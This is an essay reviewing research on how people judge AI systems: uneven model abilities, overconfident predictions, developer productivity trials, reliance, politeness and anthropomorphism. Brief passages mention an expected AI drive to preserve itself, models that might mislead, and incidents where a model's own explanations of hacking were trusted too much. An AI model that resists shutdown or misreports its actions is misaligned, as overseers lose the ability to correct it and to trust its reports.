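People can also reject a good system because it fails in an odd way. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a real chatbot that gives parenting advice, most of whose answers are very useful. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its useless answers. Some parents saw misunderstandings that a person might plausibly make, and others saw stranger ones, comparable to answering a question about car seat brands with advice on baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but only 39 percent of those who saw the strange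 ones then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of the others.

### Are newer models still uneven?

GPT-4 and Alpaca are now several generations old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models. But later research tests the two conditions the problem depends on, which are that models' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, and that users generalize as if they were the same.

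Two of the original researchers took up the first condition in a follow-up, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can nearly always recognize one. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94 percent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and they misjudged whether something was an example about 28 percent of the time. The paper reports the second figure as 55 percent because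 its scale counts random guessing as 100.

The leading models of late 2026 are much more reliable, though still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variations. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, would answer all four variations correctly four times in a row for 92 percent of the groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 would do so for 74 percent.

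Users would find the failures hard to predict, because a model that failed one variation was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. That variation produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11. A user who had tried one of those three would have had no reason to expect failures on the fourth.

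Models and people also struggled with different kinds of question. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and models' accuracy was −0.64.

These results exaggerate how uneven the models are in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models they tried had answered incorrectly, and looked for ones where a failure would seem absurd. The figures for people and models also come from different sets of questions. Even on questions chosen this way, a user who expected one of the best models to get the next one right would be wrong only two to four times in a hundred.

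On some kinds of reasoning, people and models have difficulty with similar problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems about finding the best explanation, and found a correlation of 0.67 between people's accuracy and models' accuracy. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used computer code deliberately made hard to read. Small models trained to reason step by step tended to fail where people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, but models without that training showed almost no such tendency. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models with a national cohort of students on ten years of mathematics exam questions. How closely a model's failures matched the students' depended on how capable the model was, and giving models more time to reason changed which questions they got right.

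The bookkeeper's assumption may therefore be fairly safe within one kind of reasoning task, but much less safe across different kinds, such as logic and counting objects in a photograph. Even within one kind of task, it can lead people to underrate a strong model. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that none of the three human attempts had solved.

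### Do users still generalize too much?

People carry their impressions of an AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people an assistant for checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was a script that was right 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time on the three tasks, which came in random order. Each task had ten questions. Before each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant do it, then saw the correct answer.

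If a participant finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given how sure they said they were at the start. The more accurate they believed the assistant to be, the more often they let it answer.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since an assistant that does well at one task may be a better product, and a participant can't know in advance that someone has scripted its accuracy separately for each task. Slow updating made the carryover more of a problem, because a participant who came from the picture questions to the grammar task needed to lose confidence quickly, within only ten answers. Real users often have less information,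 because nobody tells them which answers were right, and a well-written explanation can make a wrong one convincing.

Users still generalize from a few answers, and models' abilities remain uneven. Neither finding shows whether a stronger model still does worse when mistakes have serious consequences. Biswas and colleagues used a script rather than a real model, and the studies of newer models didn't let users choose which questions to delegate. A fair test would let people try two current models briefly, choose what to give each one, and bear the consequences of the errors.

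A theoretical paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), suggests that companies could have this problem even if workers judged models accurately. Doing a task without AI takes effort, which workers weigh against the value to the organization. They therefore delegate more than is best for the organization, and the excess grows as the model's abilities become more uneven. Cautious users, on the other hand, can miss improvements. When a new version gets better at something they have stopped asking for, they can't infer that from the tasks they still give it. If B's errors led the bookkeeper to go back to giving it only sums, for example, she wouldn't notice when a later version learned the ordinary tax rules.

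## Users whose confidence grows faster than their accuracy

Chatbots usually explain their answers, so a user can consider the explanation as well as whether the last answer was right. Someone who knows why a model gave one answer might expect to be better at predicting the next.

One test of this is *counterfactual simulatability*. A person sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The more the explanation improves these predictions, the more useful it is. People have to predict the answer itself, including when it is wrong, whereas the human generalization function concerns whether they expect the next answer to be right.

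### Predicting a robot's answers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In the first phase, participants saw a question, the answer from a "robot", and a changed question. They rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that they could work out the robot's answer to the changed question, and then had to choose yes or no. In the second phase, they could also read GPT-4's explanation.

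Mean confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more right answers out of 700.

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker wording, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
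| New question by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Condition added to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so chance could explain any of the changes. The type of question mattered much more than the explanation. When the new question was close to the old one, many people predicted the same answer again and were usually right. Participants did worse than a coin toss on the last row, which has questions like whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 meters higher. They did about as well as a coin toss on the three sets that language models had written freely, even though the models were told to write questions whose answers they could confidently guess.

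According to Hong and Roth, an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. At other times, a plausible detail misled people. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous.

The size of the overconfidence is uncertain because people rated their confidence on a five-point scale, not as a probability. The instructions told them to choose 1 if they couldn't predict the answer at all, so 1 might mean 50 percent. If it does, and if 5 means 100 percent and the steps between are equal, confidence rose from about 78 to 92 percent. People would then have been overconfident by 16 points without explanations and by 29 points with them.

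The explanations may not have caused all of that increase. Participants seem to have seen the same questions in both phases, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations, so familiarity could have made people more confident. The instructions also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the new question, although GPT-4 had written it about the original one, so anyone who took the instructions literally had a good reason to feel sure. The sample was also small, with 28 participants, and unusual, since 18 of them used language models frequently and most were interested in AI. They might be better than the public at predicting GPT-4, or more used to believing it.

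Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and reported much larger gains. These models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of the weaker of the two models rose by 22 to 39 points, depending on the type of question and explanation. But its accuracy on the questions it answered changed by only −3 to +7 points, so most of the improvement came from answering more often. It may have been able to answer the extra questions correctly without the explanations, in which case they mainly made it decline less often.

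### Carlini's forecasting game

Overconfidence is easier to measure when people give their predictions as probabilities. In the online game *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), players read a question or task, such as finding the best move in a chess position, and gave the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 would get it right. Carlini built the game because many people spoke confidently about what language models could never do, apparently without knowing what current models could do.

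The game scores each forecast by *log loss*. If a player gave probability *p* to what happened, the loss is −ln *p*, and lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent always has a loss of 0.69. A forecast of 90 percent has a loss of 0.11 if the player is right and 2.30 if not, so a player who always says 90 percent must be right more than about 73 percent of the time to beat one who always says 50.

At the end, players learn whether they were overconfident and how much better they would have scored with the same guesses and better-judged confidence. Carlini also published other players' average loss on each of the 28 questions. It was worse than 0.69 on 26 of them. The exceptions were the example question, about the capital of France, and an integration problem. The average across all questions was 1.40, about what someone would get by always claiming 99 percent confidence and being right 70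 percent of the time.

The typical player may not have been this overconfident. Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes heavily, so if three people say 50 percent and a fourth gives the true outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance, their average loss is 2.25. Carlini also invited readers to send in questions that reveal *surprising* strengths or weaknesses. If the original questions were of that kind, even people with sensible expectations of GPT-4 would have done badly. The results page doesn't list how many people played or who they were.

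The students and Carlini's players made predictions but did not have to act on them. Their results are therefore evidence of overconfidence, but cannot show whether people's actions match what they say about models.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In METR's trial of AI programming tools, people did act on their beliefs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed jobs that their projects needed, mostly of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed or forbade AI for each job at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor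 with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs between February and June 2025 and were paid $150 an hour.

The results are easiest to compare for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
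| Measured | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Instead it added 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent. The outside experts knew the study's design and could earn money for accurate forecasts, but their forecasts were even further off. Earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks had found that AI made people 21 and 56 percent faster, and the experts may have assumed that those results would carry over to experienced people working on code they knew well.

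The programmers misjudged the effect of AI specifically, but they were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

The measured slowdown comes from times that the programmers themselves reported after each job. But each programmer did only about 15 jobs, all different, and did each one either with AI or without it. To notice a 19 percent slowdown, a programmer would have had to compare seven or eight jobs done with AI to a similar number done without it, and allow for differences in difficulty. A page of code that AI has just written is much easier to notice than the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, which comes in small pieces. Programmers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they might have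 mistaken for taking less time.

The programmers were overconfident, but their behavior matched what they said. They said AI made them faster, and they used it in about 84 percent of the recorded jobs where they were allowed to. Their belief may have contributed to the slowdown, since someone who thinks a tool saves time will keep using it on jobs where it doesn't. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism among the five factors they consider likely causes.

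They also caution against generalizing from the slowdown, because the participants knew their projects extremely well and AI might help a great deal with small new projects or unfamiliar code. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, assumes that AI's effects vary between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the chance of a slowdown is between 66 and 79 percent, and the 2025 data are compatible with large effects in either direction. Whether these 16 programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work is a separate question.

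### Newer tools

The 19 percent slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when tools that could do longer tasks on their own were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

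METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with it and 20 without. AI would cut the total time almost in half, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves the tenth job out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

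METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and some people probably declined because of that. Still, turning down paid work rather than doing without AI suggests that people believe it helps them. That doesn't make their estimates accurate, since the programmers in the first trial presumably believed it too.

Users have become more enthusiastic about how much AI raises their productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *valuable* AI made their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before, like building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

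METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned to correct for overconfidence, they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. Two of them had public examples of the work, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is weak because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

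The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Nobody had to pay, so this is another stated view rather than evidence from behavior.

A newer design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for the same job, making a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot measured the advantage of one model over another, not the advantage of using AI over using none.

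AI very probably makes many programmers faster now, but it is harder to say whether they still overestimate the speedup. In May 2026 METR knew of only one study that had both asked people about the effect and measured it in the same people, the trial from early 2025. The question also matters for forecasts of AI progress, because METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic drew partly on employee surveys, as Lorica notes.

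### Asking about trust and observing reliance

A person's statements and behavior would conflict if, for example, they said they didn't trust a chatbot and then used its answers without checking them. To find such cases, researchers have to observe what people do as well as ask them. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call what a person does *reliance* and treat trust as involving a state of mind.

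Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments, with 50 people in each, using a trivia game. A player sees a question such as "What is the capital of Estonia?" and only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". The player then either relies on the hidden answer or chooses to look it up later. Relying gains points if the answer is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking it up scores zero. After playing with an agent, the player rates how competent, warm and humanlike it was.

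One experiment compared two agents on the same 30 geography questions. The first sounded certain on ten questions and moderately sure on the other 20, using phrases like "I'm pretty sure it's...". The second sounded moderately sure on 20 and doubtful on ten. Players rated the first as more competent (3.35 out of 5, against 2.45), and 74 percent would work with it again, compared with 40 percent for the second. But when the agents sounded moderately sure, players relied on the second more often, 57 percent of the time against 52 percent for the first.

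Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a gap between what people say and what they do, but the two are easy to reconcile. "I'm pretty sure" is a bad sign from an agent that is usually certain and a good sign from one that is usually doubtful. The players rated each agent as a whole but decided whether to rely on it one answer at a time. Over all 30 questions, they relied on the first agent about 67 percent of the time and on the second about 42 percent, which agrees with their ratings. The five-point difference is also less certain than it looks, because the test behind it treats 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same data as separate observations, which makes almost any difference appear significant.

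In another experiment, one agent began half its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". On average, greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33 percent and of competence by 8 percent, but reliance by less than 2 percent. A company that collected only ratings could easily overestimate how much friendliness increased users' reliance on its product. The ratings were still related to behavior, since players who saw a bigger increase in the agent's competence tended to rely on it more.

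The third experiment varied the subject. Players relied on 90 percent of the confident answers about college mathematics and 83 percent of those about law. They relied on 15 percent of the doubtful answers about mathematics and 7 percent of those about law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as calculators, although a language model doesn't work like one. If so, the players were assuming something that many of them might reject if asked, but nobody asked them. A more ordinary explanation is that the answer to a question about abstract polynomials is hard to look up.

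The game has no penalty for looking things up, and the points don't affect anyone's pay, so the percentages may differ in ordinary use. The comparisons between agents are more informative, but they can't show whether people relied on the agents too much, because that depends on how often the agents were right.

Repeating the game with new people for every new chatbot would be slow, so Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried having language models play the users. One small model looked up every answer. Another, Phi-3.5, relied on doubtful answers 66 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the topic, while people had done so 6 to 15 percent of the time. Wang and Hu then tried using the probability a model gave to each choice, but even the most accurate model missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average.

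That model was also poor at predicting how reliance differs between subjects, with an average error of 8.3 points. Assuming no difference between subjects gives an error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. They also had to guess which phrase went with which question, because Zhou and colleagues had published group averages but not individual choices.

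## People who deny that a chatbot has a mind but treat it as if it had one

Some people say that a chatbot is only software and still thank it, apologize to it or soften their criticism of it. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford found in experiments that people also applied social rules to desktop computers, although they denied doing so. Researchers call the resulting theory "computers are social actors", or CASA.

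### Politeness to a desktop computer

People usually give a kinder opinion of someone's work when that person asks for it than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people treat computers with the same courtesy. Heyselaar (2023) describes their procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

Thirty students each used a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. They believed the program chose the facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone got the same ones. They then took a 12-question test, and the program marked the same eight answers right for everyone. After each question, the screen also displayed praise for the computer's teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". The text never used the word "I" or the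 student's name.

The students rated the session on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten did this on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. Those who stayed at the same computer averaged 5.6 on a combined index, against 4.5 for those who moved to the other computer. Ratings from the same-computer group also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that these students were telling white lies. A second experiment, with a talking computer, had the same result.

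Participants in such experiments insisted that they weren't following any rules of politeness. At least some of them were probably wrong about their own behavior, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about the effect of position. Their politeness doesn't contradict the claim that the computer has no feelings, because people can be polite out of habit, the way Norman's calculator users pressed keys they knew to be unnecessary.

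Another experiment, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), measured whether people took a computer's advice. Fifty-six students ranked 12 items, such as a jackknife and a mirror, by their importance for surviving in a desert, then exchanged information with a computer and ranked the items again. The program secretly based its ranking on each student's own, so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer moved closer to its ranking than students who expected to be judged alone. They also rated its information as better and friendlier. Calling the student and the computer the "blue team" made no difference.

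Nass and colleagues concluded that people treat a computer as a teammate when they depend on it. Self-interest could also explain their results, because someone whose evaluation depends on a computer's answers has a good reason to pay attention to them, whatever they think a computer is.

### A replication that found no politeness

The theory implies the effect should last. Nass and Byron Reeves argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, regardless of what they know about computers. In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*,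 a study of how people talk to language models, accepts this explanation and therefore expects the effect to appear with chatbots.

Heyselaar also mentions that the study may be flawed because people now tend to assume that all computers are connected. Those who moved to another room may therefore have been polite there too. The scores are compatible with this, because 5.7 is close to the original polite rating of 5.6 and well above 4.5. But the Dutch participants may simply have liked the session more than the Stanford students did thirty years earlier.

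The effect had not appeared in an earlier study, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*. Its 25 participants tried handheld computers and a smartphone, and they mentioned fewer things they liked and more they disliked when the device was present. In an experiment by Schechtman, everyone typed to the same kind of scripted program, but those who thought they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared supposedly human interviewers with computer ones. People's reports about the two didn't differ, but they tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human. Their behavior toward humans and machines differed more than what they said about them, which is the opposite of what the politeness experiment found.

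### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anthropomorphism. *Mindful* anthropomorphism is deliberately attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human, and *mindless* anthropomorphism is doing so unconsciously, in response to simple cues such as a name. Someone who thinks it over and concludes that a chatbot understands them is anthropomorphizing mindfully, while someone who avoids being rude to it without ever having considered the question is doing so mindlessly.

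Nass and Moon used the word "anthropomorphism" for a sincere belief that computers are like people, so they would not have applied it to mindlessly treating a computer as a person. They argued that anthropomorphism couldn't explain their results, because their participants didn't believe that computers are like people.

Mindless anthropomorphism is also hard to measure with a questionnaire. Novozhilova and colleagues asked 76 students whether a chatbot was humanlike, natural and lifelike to measure mindful anthropomorphism, and whether it had qualities such as being attractive, exciting, pleasant and friendly to measure the mindless kind. Students gave a considered opinion on both scales. Several of the "mindless" items could also describe a beach holiday, so a high score need not mean that anyone has unconsciously taken a chatbot for a person.

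The same study also measured behavior. Each student was entered in a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of the prize they would give to an animal charity. Giving the chatbot a name (Benji) and a short life story didn't increase donations, but 82 percent of the students offered the full $10, which left little room for an increase.

### A description and a questionnaire from the same people

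A larger study collected both an indirect and a direct measure from each participant. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had 1,101 people talk to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes about a subject such as planning a trip or coping with burnout. All of them knew it was an AI system. For 565 people, the researchers instructed the model to write as though it were sentient and had a body, emotions and a personal history, and to agree if a user suggested going for a run. For the other 536, they instructed it to do none of this and to avoid the word "I" and any expression of empathy.

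Afterwards, participants described the chatbot in a short paragraph and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers scored the descriptions with a program called AnthroScore. It removes each mention of the chatbot and uses a language model to estimate whether a human pronoun ("she") or a nonhuman one ("it") is more likely in the gap. A sentence like "___ listened to my problems" gets a high score because its subject is usually a person.

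| | Humanlike version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Description: median odds of human over nonhuman wording | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Questionnaire average (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Machine-like (1) to human-like (5) | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious (1) to conscious (5) | 3.83 | 3.23 |

Ibrahim and colleagues report that both measures were higher for the humanlike version and that both differences were statistically significant. But the questionnaire separated the groups much better. If you pick one person from each group at random, the one who used the humanlike version has about a 71 percent chance of giving the higher questionnaire score. For the descriptions, the published test statistic implies a chance of only about 52 percent if the test included every description. A difference that small wouldn't be significant with 1,101 people, so the researchers probably left some descriptions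 out, and the real figure may be a bit higher.

The same chatbot therefore seemed more human on both measures. But the paper doesn't report how each person's description related to their own questionnaire answers, so it's possible that everyone who used human wording also rated the chatbot as conscious, or that hardly any of them did.

On the whole, these people did not deny that the chatbot had a mind, either. They gave even the restricted version, which could tell users that it was just a language model, an average consciousness rating of 3.23, slightly above the midpoint. To find people who deny that a chatbot has a mind but treat it as if it had one, the researchers would have to examine how those who answered "completely unconscious" described it.

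The words people use about a chatbot are weak evidence of whether they think it has a mind. Most English phrases for reporting a chatbot's output are also used for people. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the software the role of a speaker. Someone may write this only to be understood.

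### What people say about consciousness

Most AI researchers seem to deny, or come close to denying, that chatbots have minds. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults for the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median researcher said 1 percent for the end of 2024, 25 percent for 2034 and 70 percent for 2100. The median member of the public said 5, 30 and 60 percent. Respondents were therefore confident that the systems of the time lacked subjective experience, but not that future systems would lack it, and the models they had in mind are now far out of date.

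*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites two other surveys in which most participants "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", but this overstates the result of at least one. Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans to place ChatGPT on a scale from clearly not having experiences to clearly having them, and 67 percent chose a point above the lowest. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that ChatGPT is conscious could do that, so this result may not conflict with the 5 percent that Dreksler and colleagues found.

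Peters also warns that a statement about consciousness need not express a belief. Some survey respondents may give the answer they think the researchers want. Others may *accept* that a chatbot is conscious, meaning that they act on that premise, perhaps to be on the safe side, without judging it to be true. The company behind the companion chatbot Replika markets it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares" but states on a help page that it is not sentient, which Peters calls strategic pretence.

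Questions about beliefs and goals are separate from questions about consciousness. Psychologists distinguish between *experience*, such as feeling pain, and *agency*, such as planning. Guingrich and Graziano (2023) measured the two separately in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, a survey of 82 Replika users and 135 other people, with four questions about whether a chatbot has a conscious mind, six about subjective experience and five about agency. Surveys of AI researchers seldom cover both. About half of the researchers in Field's survey expected advanced AI systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. A researcher could expect this and still put the chance that today's systems are conscious at 1 percent.

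### The intentional stance

Some people deny that a chatbot has a mind but treat it as if it had beliefs and goals. The main objection to calling this a contradiction is that they may talk and act this way because it helps them predict what the chatbot will do, which doesn't commit them to thinking that it is conscious.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*. You work out what a system in a given situation ought to believe and want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. When you play chess against a computer, for example, you could in principle predict its next move from its program or from the electrical state of its chips, but either would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are, and to ask what a sensible player would do. If the predictions are good,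 the strategy is justified, even if the computer has no mind.

People who study AI still argue about which words to use for language models. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* is a comic sketch of a talk about how language models make decisions. The audience objects to the word "beliefs", so the speaker switches to "subjective distributions", then to "pseudo-probability vectors", and runs out of time before presenting any results. Hullman notes in the comments that nobody objects when economists attribute beliefs to an idealized rational agent.

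In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether the stance works for language models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 differently worded questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision.

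If a model acts as if it held a belief, all 16 of its answers should be consistent with a single probability. Suppose it acts as if a patient has a 25 percent chance of kidney disease. It should then recommend a test when told to do so if the risk is above 20 percent, but not when the threshold is 33 percent. It should accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, since the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. It should refuse the bet if the prize is only two points, since 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25.

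Smolin and Wilder didn't expect perfect consistency. If *z* is the inferred belief and *p* is the chance that the model answers yes to a particular question, they assumed that

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* × ln(*z* ÷ (1 − *z*)).

Each question has its own *α* and *β*. Because *β* is positive, a higher *z* always makes yes more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

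For the most capable models, these predictions order pairs of cases correctly between 80 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't help. The predictions also remained good for a subject, or a way of posing the decision, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. When the question was posed as a bet, they often answered yes only at a higher probability, though the question was mathematically the same.

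This is good evidence that describing strong models as having beliefs helps predict what they will do, at least in one-off decisions with two possible outcomes. It isn't evidence about consciousness either way, because a hospital's risk calculator that computed a probability and compared it with a threshold would pass the same test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models really have beliefs.

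Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. An interpretationist who relies on such predictions about language models every day cannot consistently say that the models have no beliefs, though they can still say that the models feel nothing.

### What as-if talk can bring with it

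Critics of the objection reply that people rarely use "belief" in such a limited sense. When people say that someone believes something, they usually also expect that person to remember it tomorrow, to mean what they say, and to be able to explain it. Someone who uses the word for convenience may adopt these expectations too, even though they would reject them if asked. Freire and colleagues say that once people think of a model as a speaker or companion, they can easily apply a wide range of human social expectations to it.

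Stability is the easiest of these expectations to check. Smolin and Wilder had two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and a version of Google's Gemma, write out their reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So the belief a user infers from a chatbot's answer often depends on the conversation as much as on the model. A user who gets 70 percent on Monday and 45 percent in a new chat on Tuesday may be wrong to think that the chatbot changed its mind, because it may have had no settled estimate on either day, only a range of likely answers.

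A user who corrects a chatbot and gets an apology may expect it to remember the correction the following week. That expectation is reasonable if the product saves notes from one conversation to the next, as some do, but otherwise the chatbot may keep no record of the correction.

The assumption that models are sincere is more accurate than one might expect. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In that limited sense, these models' words matched their decisions. But no one had given the models a reason to mislead, and predicting a model's next decision from its stated probability doesn't show that it can accurately explain an earlier one. Anthropic's first account of its hacking incidents relied too heavily on such explanations.

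It is more useful to say which of the usual implications of "belief" one has evidence for than to ban the word. Smolin and Wilder do this when they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. The seminar audience in Hullman's sketch gained nothing from hearing "pseudo-probability vectors" instead.

### Which behaviors conflict with the denial

"It has no mind" can mean that a chatbot feels nothing, that it has no beliefs or goals, or that it lacks a particular ability such as memory. Whether someone's behavior conflicts with this denial depends on which meaning they intended.

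Most everyday politeness toward a chatbot is consistent with denying that it has a mind. People say "please" out of habit, or because they think courteous requests get better answers. Predicting that a coding program will "try" to pass a test is also consistent with that denial, unless the person is an interpretationist who also denies that the program has goals. Feeling guilty after insulting a chatbot is a harder case, which Peters gives as an example of an implicit attitude that might oppose a sincere denial. But people also cry at films about characters they know never existed, so a feeling alone is weak evidence of a belief.

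Giving something up for a chatbot's sake is good evidence that a person thinks it may have a mind. Suppose a woman says that her companion chatbot feels nothing, but cancels an evening out because the chatbot would be lonely without her. Her reason makes sense only if the chatbot can feel lonely, which she denies. If she had said that it *probably* feels nothing, her behavior might be consistent with her view. With a 1 percent chance that the chatbot can suffer, sparing it is worthwhile if the suffering would matter more than 100 times as much as what she gives up. That might justify a minute of kindness, but probably not many lost evenings.

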